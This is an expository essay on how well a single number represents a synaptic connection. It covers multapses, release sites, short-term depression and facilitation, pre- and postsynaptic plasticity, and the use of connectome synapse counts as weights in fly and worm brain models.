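The number of contacts depends strongly on the types of cell. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, traced neurons through electron microscope images of a small block of mouse visual cortex. They found 1,735 connections between pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3. Of these, 89.1% had one contact, 9.2% had two, and none had more than five. Multapses were more common in connections involving inhibitory neurons. Only 60.3% of connections from pyramidal cells to inhibitory neurons had a single contact, as did 42.6% of those in the opposite direction. These counts are lower limits, because two cells may also make contact outside the block.

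*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, by Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in human cortex, with some extreme exceptions. Each neuron received thousands of weak connections, but a few axons formed up to 50 contacts on one cell. Popular Science's *See the most detailed map of human brain matter ever created* reports that 96.5% of the connections had one contact and about 3% had two. The tissue came from a patient with epilepsy, and Shapson-Coe and colleagues could not rule out subtle effects of the disease or its treatment.

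In the fruit fly, multapses are normal. *Physical networks as network-of-networks* (Pete, Timár and colleagues, 2024) analysed a map of part of the fly's brain with 21,662 neurons and about 13.6 million contacts. Connected neurons shared about five contacts on average, and one pair shared 6,039. The calculations ignored the direction of the contacts, so these figures may combine contacts in both directions.

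Recordings from pairs of cortical neurons have found more contacts per connected pair than electron microscopy has. Fauth, Wörgötter and Tetzlaff (2015), in *The Formation of Multi-synaptic Connections*, compiled such recordings from several layers and found that connected pairs most often had between three and eight contacts and rarely one or two. Each distribution was based on only 10 to 50 connected pairs. Recordings may also miss weak connections with a single contact, while electron microscopy of a small block of tissue misses some of the contacts in a multapse.

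Another possible cause is how physiologists obtained the higher numbers. Fauth and colleagues describe them as estimates from quantal analysis, which measures the number of release sites. That number equals the number of contacts only if each contact has exactly one release site.

### Counting contacts does not count release sites

In *Estimating the Readily-Releasable Vesicle Pool Size at Synaptic Connections in the Neocortex*, Barros-Zulaica, Rahmon and colleagues (2019) explain that physiologists long assumed each contact in the cortex has one release site. They tested this by comparing recordings from 33 pairs of layer 5 cells in young rats with simulations of the same type of connection. With one site per contact, the simulated responses varied more from trial to trial than the real ones. The best match came from two to three sites per contact, which is fewer than Loebel and colleagues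 had estimated for these connections.

Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues (2016), in *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release*, counted contacts and release sites separately in connections from pyramidal cells to a type of fast-firing inhibitory neuron. The tissue came from rat cortex and from human cortex that surgeons had removed to reach deeper tumours. They estimated the number of release sites, N, by variance-mean analysis, using a drug to keep the receptors from saturating. To count contacts, they filled the cells with a dye and examined them under a light microscope.

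| Average | Human | Rat |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per connection | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Release sites per connection | 20.5 | 4.7 |
| Release sites per contact | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Vesicles docked at the membrane, per contact | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The difference in contacts was not statistically significant, but the human connections had more than four times as many release sites. Judged by the number of contacts, connections in the two species would have seemed nearly equal in strength, but the average charge that one spike sent into the receiving cell was about 4.5 times as large in the human tissue. Release probability was also higher in the human tissue, at 0.33 compared with 0.17 at the same calcium concentration. Quantal size did not differ significantly.

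The figures of 6.2 and 1.6 are ratios of group averages, and the groups overlapped only partly. Molnár and colleagues had both counts for only four human pairs and one rat pair. The human pairs averaged 5.7 sites per contact but ranged from 1.6 to 13.3. The evidence from docked vesicles is stronger because it comes from a separate method. The researchers reconstructed the *active zone*, the patch of membrane where vesicles release their contents, from electron microscope images of very thin slices. Each axon swelling had one active zone. The human zones were about twice as large as the rat zones, and their vesicles were packed nearly twice as densely.

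### When one number can replace the contacts

A connection with several contacts has an effective strength equal to the sum of their average effects at the cell body:

strength = a₁N₁p₁q₁ + a₂N₂p₂q₂ + … + a_M N_M p_M q_M

M is the number of contacts, and each contact has its own number of release sites (N), release probability (p) and quantal size (q). Here q is the voltage change at the contact itself, and a is the fraction of it that reaches the cell body. The q from an ordinary quantal analysis already includes this loss.

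An invented connection with three contacts might look like this:

| Contact | N | p | q (mV) | a | Effect at the cell body (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The total is 0.2 mV. Whether this one number can replace the other twelve depends on what the model has to predict. It does not capture variability, but it can give exactly the same average response as the three separate contacts if they add linearly, act at the same time and learn together.

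Linear addition means that each contact has the same effect regardless of the other inputs. Fauth and colleagues assume this in their model neuron, where each contact's weight is multiplied by the sending cell's firing rate. With weights of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04 and a rate v, the input is 0.10v + 0.06v + 0.04v = 0.2v, the same as from one contact of weight 0.2. Senk and colleagues note that simulators may therefore merge the contacts of a multapse when the model is linear.

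In a real dendrite, the effects of the contacts may not simply sum. *Differential role of pre- and postsynaptic neurons in the activity-dependent control* (Letellier, Levet and colleagues, 2019) describes how neighbouring contacts that are active together can set off local activity in a dendritic branch, making the branch respond with more or less than the sum of its inputs. Suppose a connection has two contacts of 0.1 mV each, on different branches. If other inputs are already exciting one branch, the contact there might add 0.3 mV while the other still adds 0.1 mV. With both contacts on the quiet branch, the same connection would add 0.2 mV, so a fixed sum cannot represent both cases. In the connections with two contacts that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped, the median distance between the contacts was 46.5 micrometres, and some were more than 100 micrometres apart on different branches.

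Timing matters because a postsynaptic potential fades. Two contacts of 0.1 mV that act together raise the voltage by 0.2 mV. If one signal arrives after the other has faded, the voltage rises by 0.1 mV twice, and a cell that needs 0.2 mV to fire stays silent. One weight with one delay can reproduce an early signal or a late one, but not a mixture of the two. For one weight to stand for both contacts, their responses must also have the same shape over time, because a slow response and a fast one do not add up to a larger copy of either.

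The condition on learning is that the change in total strength depends only on the total and the activity of the two cells, not on how the contacts divide that total. Two parallel linear weights in an artificial network meet this condition. Both multiply the same input and feed the same unit, so they have the same gradient and gradient descent changes them by the same amount. Their sum behaves exactly like one weight trained with twice the step size.

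Synapses between the same two neurons in the brain seem to share only some of the changes caused by learning. Letellier and colleagues stimulated single cultured neurons from rodent hippocampus once a second for three minutes and measured the supply of ready vesicles at 134 boutons before and after. Within one connection, boutons with few ready vesicles tended to gain them, while those with many tended to lose them. Measurement noise alone could produce some of this pattern, but it would not explain why the boutons also became more alike. A single weight could represent the net change in the connection but not the opposite changes at individual boutons.

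Dorkenwald and colleagues found that contacts between pyramidal cells fell into two overlapping size groups, small and large. A contact's size is closely related to its strength. When two cells shared two contacts, both contacts tended to belong to the same group, but within that group the size of one did not help to predict the size of the other. The researchers suggest that learning from activity common to both cells may set the group, while random fluctuations may account for much of the remaining variation in size. They no longer saw the two groups when they included a broader range of cortical synapses.

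A model may have to represent contacts separately if they can disappear, even if they share the same learning rule. In Fauth and colleagues' model, a weak contact is more likely to disappear than a strong one. A connection with one contact of strength 0.2 transmits the same signal as a connection with two contacts of strength 0.1, but the two connections have different chances of surviving.

### What nonlinear contacts add

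Song and Benna (2025), in *Parallel synapses with transmission nonlinearities enhance neuronal classification capacity*, examined what a neuron could gain from multapses even without delays or interactions in its dendrites. In their model all inputs are excitatory, and each contact turns the activity x of the sending neuron into a current through an S-shaped curve:

current = A / (1 + exp(−s(x − t)))

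A is the largest current the contact can produce, t is the activity at which the current rises fastest, and s sets how steep the rise is. Learning can adjust all three separately for each contact. The receiving neuron adds up the currents from all its contacts and fires if the total exceeds a threshold.

The curve is essential because two linear contacts, with weights w₁ and w₂, would produce a combined current of (w₁ + w₂)x, which one contact could produce alone. Two contacts with S-shaped responses and different values of t can produce a current that rises, levels off and then rises again. No single weight can produce this shape, because wx is a straight line.

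The shape matters, for example, when a neuron with two inputs should fire if either is fully active and the other silent, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but not if both are half active, at (0.5, 0.5). With one weight per input, w₁ and w₂ must each exceed the threshold for the neuron to fire at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The total at (0.5, 0.5) is the average of w₁ and w₂, so any such weights also make the neuron fire there.

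If each input has one contact with A = 1, s = 20 and t = 0.8, full activity produces a current of 0.98 and half activity only 0.002, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the cases. One curved contact per input is enough here, and more contacts allow curves with more steps for harder tasks. Dividing the current by the activity gives an "effective weight" of 0.98 at full activity and 0.005 at half activity, so no single weight describes the connection at all levels of activity.

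To measure how much a neuron gains from having several contacts per input, Song and Benna generated random patterns of activity, randomly labeled each one "fire" or "do not fire", and trained the model neuron to classify them all correctly. Its capacity is the number of patterns per input at which training succeeds half the time. For a neuron with one non-negative linear weight per input, the theoretical capacity is 1 when there are many inputs. With 100 inputs and two nonlinear contacts for each, the capacity was about 6, or roughly 600 patterns, and it rose further with more contacts.

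Two curved contacts have six adjustable numbers and a linear weight has one, so the comparison is more even than it looks. Both neurons store about one pattern per adjustable number. The extra numbers would add nothing if the contacts were linear.

The researchers also removed the limit on the number of contacts, so that each input could have almost any curve that never falls. With about 1,000 inputs, this neuron had a similar capacity to one with 10 to 15 contacts per input, and after training it used relatively few of the available contacts. Song and Benna note that the number is within the range observed in cortex. But that range varies a lot between types of connection, and most of the pyramidal connections that Dorkenwald and colleagues traced had only one contact.

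A further test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, to compare networks with nearly equal numbers of parameters. One network had 20 units in its middle layer and three curved contacts on each connection to the output units, for 17,510 parameters. An ordinary network with 22 middle units and single linear weights had 17,500. Across four network sizes, the curved contacts raised accuracy on new images by 0.75% to 2.0%. However, the ordinary networks were restricted to non-negative weights in their last layer. This matches the excitatory contacts, but artificial networks don't normally have this restriction, so the result doesn't show that curved contacts would improve a standard network.

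Some artificial networks already use a similar idea. Song and Benna point to Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, in which each connection has a learned curve instead of a weight, and the curve can fall as well as rise.

It is unknown whether the brain uses multapses in this way. Song and Benna think real synapses are unlikely to respond in exact proportion to the sending cell's firing rate, partly because they run short of vesicles. But their model has no individual spikes, and its learning procedure has access to all the patterns at once. The model also needs learning to adjust the threshold and steepness of each contact. Experiments show that learning can change the size of a synapse, but it is less clear whether learning can reliably change the shape of the synapse's response.

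## What one number leaves out when spikes repeat or synapses learn

Physiologists usually measure effective synaptic strength after the synapse has rested, but in a working brain, spikes often follow one another quickly. A release site that has just released its packet may still be empty when the next spike arrives. Synapses A and B both produce 0.2 mV on average, with release probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The first spike empties a fifth of the sites in A and four fifths in B. If no site refills before the second spike, the mean second response is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 mV in A and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 mV in B. A third spike would produce 0.128 mV and 0.008 mV.

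### Depression and facilitation

This temporary weakening is *short-term depression*. The opposite effect, *short-term facilitation*, probably occurs because calcium left over from one spike makes release more likely at the next. Tsodyks, Pawelzik and Markram (1998), in *Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*, describe both effects with two quantities that change over time. In the terms of the quantal model, x is the fraction of release sites that have a packet ready, and u is the probability that a ready site releases its packet:

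mean response to a spike = N × q × u × x

After a long rest, x is 1 and u equals p, the resting release probability, so the response is Npq as before. Each spike then changes both quantities:

x falls by ux

u rises by p(1 − u)

Between spikes they drift back to their resting values:

dx/dt = (1 − x)/D

du/dt = (p − u)/F

Here t is time, and dx/dt and du/dt are the rates at which x and u change. D is the time constant for refilling, and F is the time constant for the fading of facilitation. After one time constant, a variable has moved about 63% of the way back to its resting value. Tsodyks and colleagues wrote of synaptic "resources". The interpretation of these as sites comes from a later version of the model, which Barri and colleagues fitted to recordings. *Probabilistic inference of short-term synaptic plasticity in neocortical microcircuits* reports that some synapses need a fourth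 parameter, because the jump in u after a spike does not always match p.

For a typical depressing connection between pyramidal cells, Tsodyks and colleagues set D to 800 ms. Without facilitation, a second spike 50 ms after the first then produces 0.16 mV in A and 0.05 mV in B, so refilling adds little to the second response. Connections from pyramidal cells to inhibitory neurons, however, often facilitate. In their example, p is 0.03, D is 130 ms and F is 530 ms, which makes the second response about 1.8 times the first when spikes arrive 50 ms apart. At higher rates the sites run low here too, and the response per spike is largest at roughly 22 spikes per second.

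If the sending neuron fires irregularly at an average rate r and the synapse only depresses, the average response per spike settles at:

Npq / (1 + pDr)

For A and B, with D at 800 ms, this gives:

| Spikes per second | A (mV per spike) | B (mV per spike) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.172 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.027 |
| 50 | 0.022 | 0.006 |

At 10 spikes per second, A is almost three times as strong as B. As the rate rises, the total input per second (the response per spike times the rate) levels off at Nq/D, which does not depend on the rate or p.

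A synapse near that ceiling can still transmit a sudden change. Suppose the sending neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second. At first the sites are as full as they were before the jump, so the total input rises fivefold, from 0.27 to 1.35 mV per second in B. Then the sites run low and the total settles at 0.30. In A, the total rises from 0.77 to 3.8 and settles at 1.1. *The neural code between neocortical pyramidal neurons depends on neurotransmitter release probability* (1997) concludes from theory and recordings of connected pairs of neurons that the receiving neuron responds mainly to how fast the sending neurons fire when depression is slow, and to whether they fire together when it is fast. The recorded pairs covered a wide range between these extremes.

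Some modellers therefore write the weight as a function of time. In *Developmental depression-to-facilitation shift controls excitation-inhibition balance*, for example, w(t) is a constant multiplied by the current values of x and u. A single number can replace this function only if spikes are rare enough for the synapse to recover between them, or if firing is steady enough for x and u to settle, in which case the number depends on the firing rate.

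### Where learning can act

Changes that last for hours or longer are *long-term potentiation* if they strengthen the synapse and *long-term depression* if they weaken it. They can act through p, q or N. Doubling any of the three doubles the strength of synapse A, but the responses to later spikes differ:

| Change to synapse A | First spike after a rest (mV) | Second spike, no refilling (mV) | Average spike at 50 per second (mV) |
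|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.022 |
| p doubled | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| q doubled | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.044 |
| N doubled | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.044 |

Adding receptors mainly changes the gain, the factor that multiplies every response. Adding contacts raises N, which has the same effect on the average response. Raising p changes the gain, reliability and short-term dynamics, and at 50 spikes per second it increases the average response by only 6%.

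Markram and Tsodyks observed this pattern in connections between layer 5 pyramidal cells, which they strengthened by making both cells fire together. According to *Redistribution of synaptic efficacy between neocortical pyramidal neurons* (1996), the responses were larger afterwards only when spikes arrived at low frequencies. The synapse's total efficacy was unchanged, but more of it went to the first spikes. A single measurement at a low rate would have shown a stronger connection.

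In the 1990s physiologists argued over whether potentiation happens on the sending (presynaptic) or the receiving (postsynaptic) side of the synapse. According to the review *Presynaptic long-term plasticity*, they disagreed partly because one synapse can change in several ways, depending on how the experimenter stimulates it.

The methods also left room for dispute. A common one uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the responses divided by their mean. In the quantal model it equals √((1 − p)/(Np)), or 0.63 for synapse A, and does not depend on q. If the mean rises and the coefficient stays the same, the change was probably in the receptors. But Costa, Mizusaki and colleagues (2017), in *Functional consequences of pre- and postsynaptic expression of synaptic plasticity*, warn about "silent" synapses, which release transmitter onto a patch of membrane without working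 AMPA receptors. When such a synapse gains receptors, an electrode in the receiving cell picks up what looks like extra release, although only the receiving side has changed. They recommend using several methods in the same experiment.

The evidence for changes in N comes mostly from longer experiments. Loebel, Le Bé and colleagues (2011), in *The modular cross-synaptic nature of LTP/LTD following on-going neural activity*, recorded from the same pairs of pyramidal cells twice, 12 hours apart. The strength of a connection at the second recording was between 0.08 and 14 times its strength at the first. Changes in the estimated number of release sites explained these differences, while the response to a packet at each site stayed about the same. They suggest that synapses gain and lose whole modules, each with a sending and a receiving part.

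N can also change faster. At one type of hippocampal synapse, *Recruitment of release sites underlies chemical presynaptic potentiation* found structural changes after 15 minutes in forskolin, a drug that strengthens the synapse, and concluded that additional release sites contributed to the strengthening.

### Learning with two factors instead of one

Most models of learning adjust a single weight. Costa, Froemke and colleagues (2015), in *Unified pre- and postsynaptic long-term plasticity enables reliable and flexible learning*, built one in which the weight is the product of p and q and each factor has its own rule. Both rules depend on the timing of spikes in the two cells, which the model tracks with "traces". A trace jumps by 1 at each spike and then fades exponentially. S is a trace of the sending cell's spikes, with a time constant of 49 ms. The receiving cell has a fast trace, R₁,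 with a time constant of 12.5 ms, and a slow one, R₂, with a time constant of 418 ms. The rules are:

change in q = c × S × R₁, whenever the receiving cell fires

change in p = d₁ × S × R₂ − d₂ × R₁ × R₂, whenever the sending cell fires

The constants c, d₁ and d₂ set the size of each change. If the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, S is still high and q rises, but only if the receiving cell had also fired shortly before. That earlier spike leaves a fifth of its trace in R₁ after 20 ms and about 2% after 50 ms, so strengthening the receptors requires the receiving cell to fire rapidly. If the receiving cell fires just before the sending cell, R₁ is high and p falls.

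The data came from earlier experiments on pairs of layer 5 pyramidal cells in the visual cortex of young rats. These experiments used ten procedures, pairing spikes at five frequencies with the sending cell firing 10 ms before or after the receiving cell. Costa and colleagues estimated p and q before and after each procedure from the mean and variance of the responses, with N fixed at 5.5, and fitted six parameters to the changes. Potentiation involved both p and q, while depression involved only p.

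These estimates depend on the fixed N, but they changed as expected when tested. A drug that blocks AMPA receptors lowered the estimated q but not p, and reducing calcium lowered p but not q. The fitted model also matched experiments it had not been fitted to. When a drug blocked nitric oxide, which carries a signal back to the sending cell, only the increase in q remained.

Ten years later, Costa, Froemke and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, replaced the parameters because of an error in the fitting code. The new values, given above, fit the data virtually as well as the old ones, although one constant, d₂, is about 45 times smaller. The correction gives no new results for the simulations of learning, so the exact sizes of the simulated effects are less certain than the fit.

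One effect is on reliability, and it follows from a formula that does not depend on the corrected parameters. For a single response against background noise, Costa and colleagues define the signal-to-noise ratio as:

2(Npq)² / (Nq²p(1 − p) + 2σ²)

σ² is the variance of the noise. With their starting values (N = 1, p = 0.5, q = 1 and σ² = 0.5, in arbitrary units) the ratio is 0.4. Doubling q doubles the mean response and raises the ratio to 1. Doubling p also doubles the mean but raises the ratio to 2, because a site that always releases adds no variability. A rule that only adjusts the mean can't distinguish these two outcomes. The advantage is greatest for the first spike, since a synapse with a high p depresses more afterwards, but in their simulations the summed response to a train was still more reliable than with changes in q alone.

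Recordings from living animals also suggest that both p and q can change. In an earlier experiment, researchers repeatedly paired a tone with stimulation of the nucleus basalis, a region deep in the brain, and responses to that tone became larger and less variable. Costa and colleagues attribute this to a 46% rise in p and a 16% rise in q, but they had to assume a starting p of 0.5 and a constant N, so the exact split between p and q is uncertain.

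The second effect is faster relearning. In a simulation, one neuron received 100 inputs, and the group of inputs that fired fastest alternated between two locations. When the neuron learned the second location, p fell quickly at the inputs from the first, but most of the increase in q remained. When the first pattern came back, only p had to recover, and relearning took about a tenth of the time. A made-up example shows how a single strength value can hide this trace. A connection starts with Np = 0.4 and q = 0.5 mV, a strength of 0.2 mV. Learning raises these to 0.8 and 0.75 mV, a strength of 0.6 mV. Later activity lowers Np to 0.27, which brings the strength back to about 0.2 mV. The table entry is the same as at the start, but q is still 0.75 mV, so only Np has to recover for the connection to regain its learned strength.

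This result relies on q falling slowly. The recordings showed no decrease in q, so Costa and colleagues added a gradual one. For convenience, they made it orders of magnitude faster than experiments suggest. Their 2017 review acknowledges that other experiments have found that q can fall during long-term depression. The effect needs two factors that multiply and change at different speeds, so it would work equally well if p were the slow one.

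The same review also presents a simulation of neurons that excite one another through depressing synapses. Raising either p or q made the network respond sooner to a stimulus, but raising p shortened the delay about twice as much, even though the peak responses were identical.

Costa, Padamsey and colleagues (2017), in *Synaptic Transmission Optimization Predicts Expression Loci of Long-Term Plasticity*, propose that potentiation moves a synapse towards a target mean with as little variability as possible, so whether p or q changes depends on the synapse's starting point. A synapse with a very low q should first gain receptors, and later changes are more likely to involve release. The theory took the total change in strength from the data and predicted only how it was divided between p and q. With the target as its only free parameter, it did this well for individual experiments. In one set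 of cortical recordings not used for fitting, the correlation between predicted and observed changes was 0.82 for q and 0.66 for p. As the Tsodyks-Markram equations predict, changes in p correlated with changes in short-term dynamics (a correlation of 0.51), while changes in q did not.

### Changing strength without changing the wiring

The strength of a connection can also change without learning. Neuromodulators such as acetylcholine and noradrenaline alter how neurons and synapses work, often across a whole region at once. *Separable actions of acetylcholine and noradrenaline on neuronal ensemble formation* models hippocampal synapses by multiplying versions of u and x by a separate scaling factor. In such a model, a neuromodulator could change the effective strength by acting on either release or the scaling factor, while every contact stayed in place.

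Halving p and halving q have different effects when spikes repeat. If a neuromodulator halves p in synapse B, from 0.8 to 0.4, the first response falls from 0.2 to 0.1 mV. Without refilling, the second response rises from 0.04 to 0.06 mV, because the first spike now leaves more sites full. At a steady 50 spikes per second, the average response hardly changes. Halving q instead would halve all of these responses. The neuromodulator therefore "halves the weight" for the first spike in both cases, but for later spikes only if it acts on q.

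### When a constant is good enough

Builders of large models can reasonably defend using a single number, because they often want to predict average firing rates and a cortical neuron adds up so many inputs that much of the detail disappears in the sum. If 100 independent synapses like A are active together, the total is 20 mV with a standard deviation of about 1.3 mV. For 100 like B, the total is the same and the standard deviation is about 0.4 mV. In A, the standard deviation is 63% of the mean for a single response but only 6% for the sum.

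Short-term dynamics also become simpler when inputs change slowly, because the synapse has time to settle and its output depends only on the current rate. If that rate stays well below 1/(pD), which is about 6 spikes per second for A and 1.6 for B, depression is weak and Npq serves as a constant weight. Otherwise, a modeller can fit a constant weight at the usual rate. Tsodyks and colleagues show that their network equations reduce to an older set with constant weights if transmission does not depend on frequency.

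Even so, the constant used as the weight may depend on whether it has to describe the total response or the effect of a small change in firing rate. At 10 spikes per second, A contributes 0.077 mV per spike, but after the synapse settles, an eleventh spike per second adds only about 0.03 mV to the total. A straight line can describe both, but its slope has to be about 0.03 mV, with the remainder in the constant b of the artificial unit, so the weight is no longer the average response to a spike.

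D determines how far apart spikes must be for the resting strength to apply. When D is 200 ms, which Costa and colleagues take as typical for connections between pyramidal cells, B recovers 99% of its strength within a second. When D is 800 ms, that recovery takes about three and a half seconds.

London, Schreibman and colleagues (2002), in *The information efficacy of a synapse*, show that a single constant can describe a synapse's effect on the number of output spikes but not on their timing. They simulated a neuron with 500 background synapses and changed the shape of the postsynaptic potential from one additional synapse, keeping the total charge the same. A brief potential and a broad one were followed by almost equal numbers of output spikes, 978 and 961, but the spikes after the brief potential were much more precisely timed. They also measured how much information the input spikes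 carried about the output spikes, which was 18.2 bits per second for a potential that peaked after 1 ms and 5.4 for one that peaked after 14.5 ms.

A population's average firing rate can also be misleading. If every sending neuron fires 10 times per second through a synapse like A, each contributes 0.77 mV per second. If half are silent and the others fire 20 times per second, the average rate is the same but the average contribution drops to 0.48 mV per second. A constant weight would give the same total in both cases. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Makes Neurons Sensitive to the Distribution of Presynaptic Population* uses the Tsodyks-Markram equations to examine how the response depends on the way firing rates are distributed across the sending neurons. In the model of *Long-term plasticity determines the postsynaptic response to correlated afferents*, the number of release sites that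 makes the receiving neuron fire most is smaller when the sending neurons are more synchronised, because transmitter beyond what the cell needs to reach its threshold is wasted.

In networks with feedback, the omitted dynamics can determine what activity is possible. Tsodyks and colleagues analysed a group of interconnected excitatory neurons. With constant weights, activity may have no stable level, because more firing produces more excitation. Synaptic depression limits the excitation and can create a stable level, which the network approaches through fading oscillations. When they added inhibitory neurons, the model also produced rhythms and irregular activity that the constant-weight equations do not. Refitting the constants would not reproduce these patterns, because they arise from the synapses changing during the activity.

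## Wiring diagrams that use synapse counts as weights

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first version of FlyWire, a connectome of the adult fruit fly's brain, took 33 person-years of proofreading, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026).

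A wiring diagram gives a modeller a table of *synapse counts*, the number of contacts from each neuron to each other neuron. *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis* (2026) describes the table for the central nervous system of a male fly, which has 166,700 neurons, 25.6 million connections and 124 million contacts. Three quarters of the connections have fewer than five contacts.

The images also show where each contact is and how large it is. Size is a useful clue to strength, although *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* notes that the two are not perfectly correlated. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, note that the images do not show the excitability of each neuron, the state of its neuromodulators, the plasticity of its synapses or its gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. They conclude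 that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights.

### The recipe and its assumptions

Many simulations use the counts as weights anyway, with a simple recipe:

weight = synapse count × sign × constant

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied it to 127,400 neurons of the fly brain. The sign is +1 if the sending neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The constant, the only parameter they tuned, is 0.275 mV for every contact in the brain, so an excitatory connection with five contacts has a weight of 1.375 mV. They chose this value so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times per second would drive one motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate.

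Each spike adds the weight to an input that decays with a time constant of 5 ms, and the cell's voltage follows that input with a time constant of 20 ms. The peak change in voltage therefore differs from the weight, and is only about 0.04 mV for one contact. A resting cell in the model is 7 mV below its threshold, so about 160 excitatory contacts would have to be active at once to make it fire.

The recipe needs several assumptions:

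- Every contact has the same strength. In the terms of the quantal model, N × p × q is the same at all of them, although contacts differ in their number of release sites.
- Contacts add up in proportion to their number, wherever they are on the receiving cell.
- Every spike has the same effect. Release never fails, and the synapse neither depresses nor facilitates.
- A neuron excites all its targets or inhibits all of them, and software can tell which from the images.
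- An inhibitory contact is exactly as strong as an excitatory one.
- Signals travel only through the contacts in the table, and not through gap junctions or by diffusing between cells.

Shiu and colleagues also gave all neurons the same threshold and time constants, and assumed that a neuron is silent until something drives it.

The sign of a weight can also be uncertain. Software predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images, and *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 94% accuracy for neurons whose transmitter was already known. Some neurons release more than one transmitter. Even when the transmitter is correct, studies may disagree on its sign. Shiu and colleagues count serotonin as excitatory. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024), in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, count it as inhibitory, and *Pre-registered spectral and certified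 mixing analysis* sets it to zero by default. Conventions also differ for dopamine and octopamine, and about 7% of the fly's neurons use one of these three transmitters.

### What coarse weights can predict

Even so, many predictions may not need accurate weights. Which neurons a signal reaches may depend mostly on the wiring, the signs of the connections and the large differences in synapse count. The results of Shiu and colleagues support this view fairly well.

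When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for the movement that the motor neuron in their model controls. The model predicted that 11 types would cause this movement, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95 types, 4 also caused it. The model was right for 95% of the types, though always predicting "no movement" would have been right for 87%. Across all 164 predictions the researchers could check, 91% were correct. Excluding this screen, 84% were correct.

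Another test involved two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna, which make 103 and 78 synapses with the same neuron in a grooming circuit. In the model, only the first group strongly excited this target neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed the result. The second group also drives three neurons that appear to inhibit the target, and silencing these three in the simulation restored the target's response. The two counts alone would have suggested similar effects, so predicting the difference required the counts for other connections in the circuit as well.

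Shiu and colleagues also changed the constant by 30% in either direction, and accuracy fell only to 85% or 88%. But this multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it does not test whether the weights are right relative to one another. When they shuffled the weights at random, the sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all of them before. It is still unclear how much less accurate the model would be if each weight were off by its own factor of two or three, which is the sort of error to expect from ignoring p and q.

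Errors in sign can make the model much less accurate. Glutamate, which excites neurons in the mammalian cortex, usually inhibits them in the fly. When the researchers treated it as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false positives in the screen rose from 1% to 16%. The model also failed to reproduce the effect of a cell type called Phantom, which triggers the feeding movement in real flies. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but that neuron is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it has no effect.

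### Measured signals in the worm

A more direct test of the weights is to stimulate one neuron and measure how the others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) did this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, using a worm with about 300 neurons. They used a laser to activate single neurons in the heads of 113 worms, one every 30 seconds, and tracked the activity of the others with a fluorescent protein. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, and in 1,310 of them the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

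A response may have travelled through several other neurons, so it cannot be compared with a single synapse count. The researchers therefore simulated the whole network, using synapse counts as weights and estimating their signs from gene expression. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall fit was poor. R² was below zero, which means the simulation's predictions were worse than predicting the average response for every pair.

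Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor. One reason is that some signals bypass the synapses. The fit was somewhat better in mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and other substances that diffuse between cells, and in 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. The simulation's assumptions about timing may also have contributed to the mismatch, as may the fact that the worms were immobilised and less active than normal.

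*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* reaches a more favourable conclusion about the wiring. Its model also allows weights only where the connectome has synapses, and fits them to recordings of stimulated worms. In worms not used for fitting, the model's predictions matched the measured responses 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding extra connections did not help.

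Part of the disagreement may be about how to measure fit. Responses vary a lot from trial to trial, so a model can come close to the limit set by their reproducibility and still be far from a perfect fit. In any case, the success depended on fitted weights, so it is evidence that the map of connections is informative, but not that synapse counts measure synaptic strength. *Optimization of connectome weights for a neural network model* reports a similar result for worm locomotion. A model that used the anatomical weights directly could not reproduce the path from neurons to behavior, so the researchers had it learn the weights.

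### Learning the strengths from a task

Recordings like these are rare. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, instead searched for strengths that would let a circuit do its job. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. They fixed the wiring, signs and synapse counts, but gave each pair of cell types its own constant by which to multiply the count. Strength was therefore proportional to synapse count within a pair of types, but five contacts from one type could outweigh ten from another. With two further parameters for each cell type, the model had 734 unknowns for 1.5 million connections.

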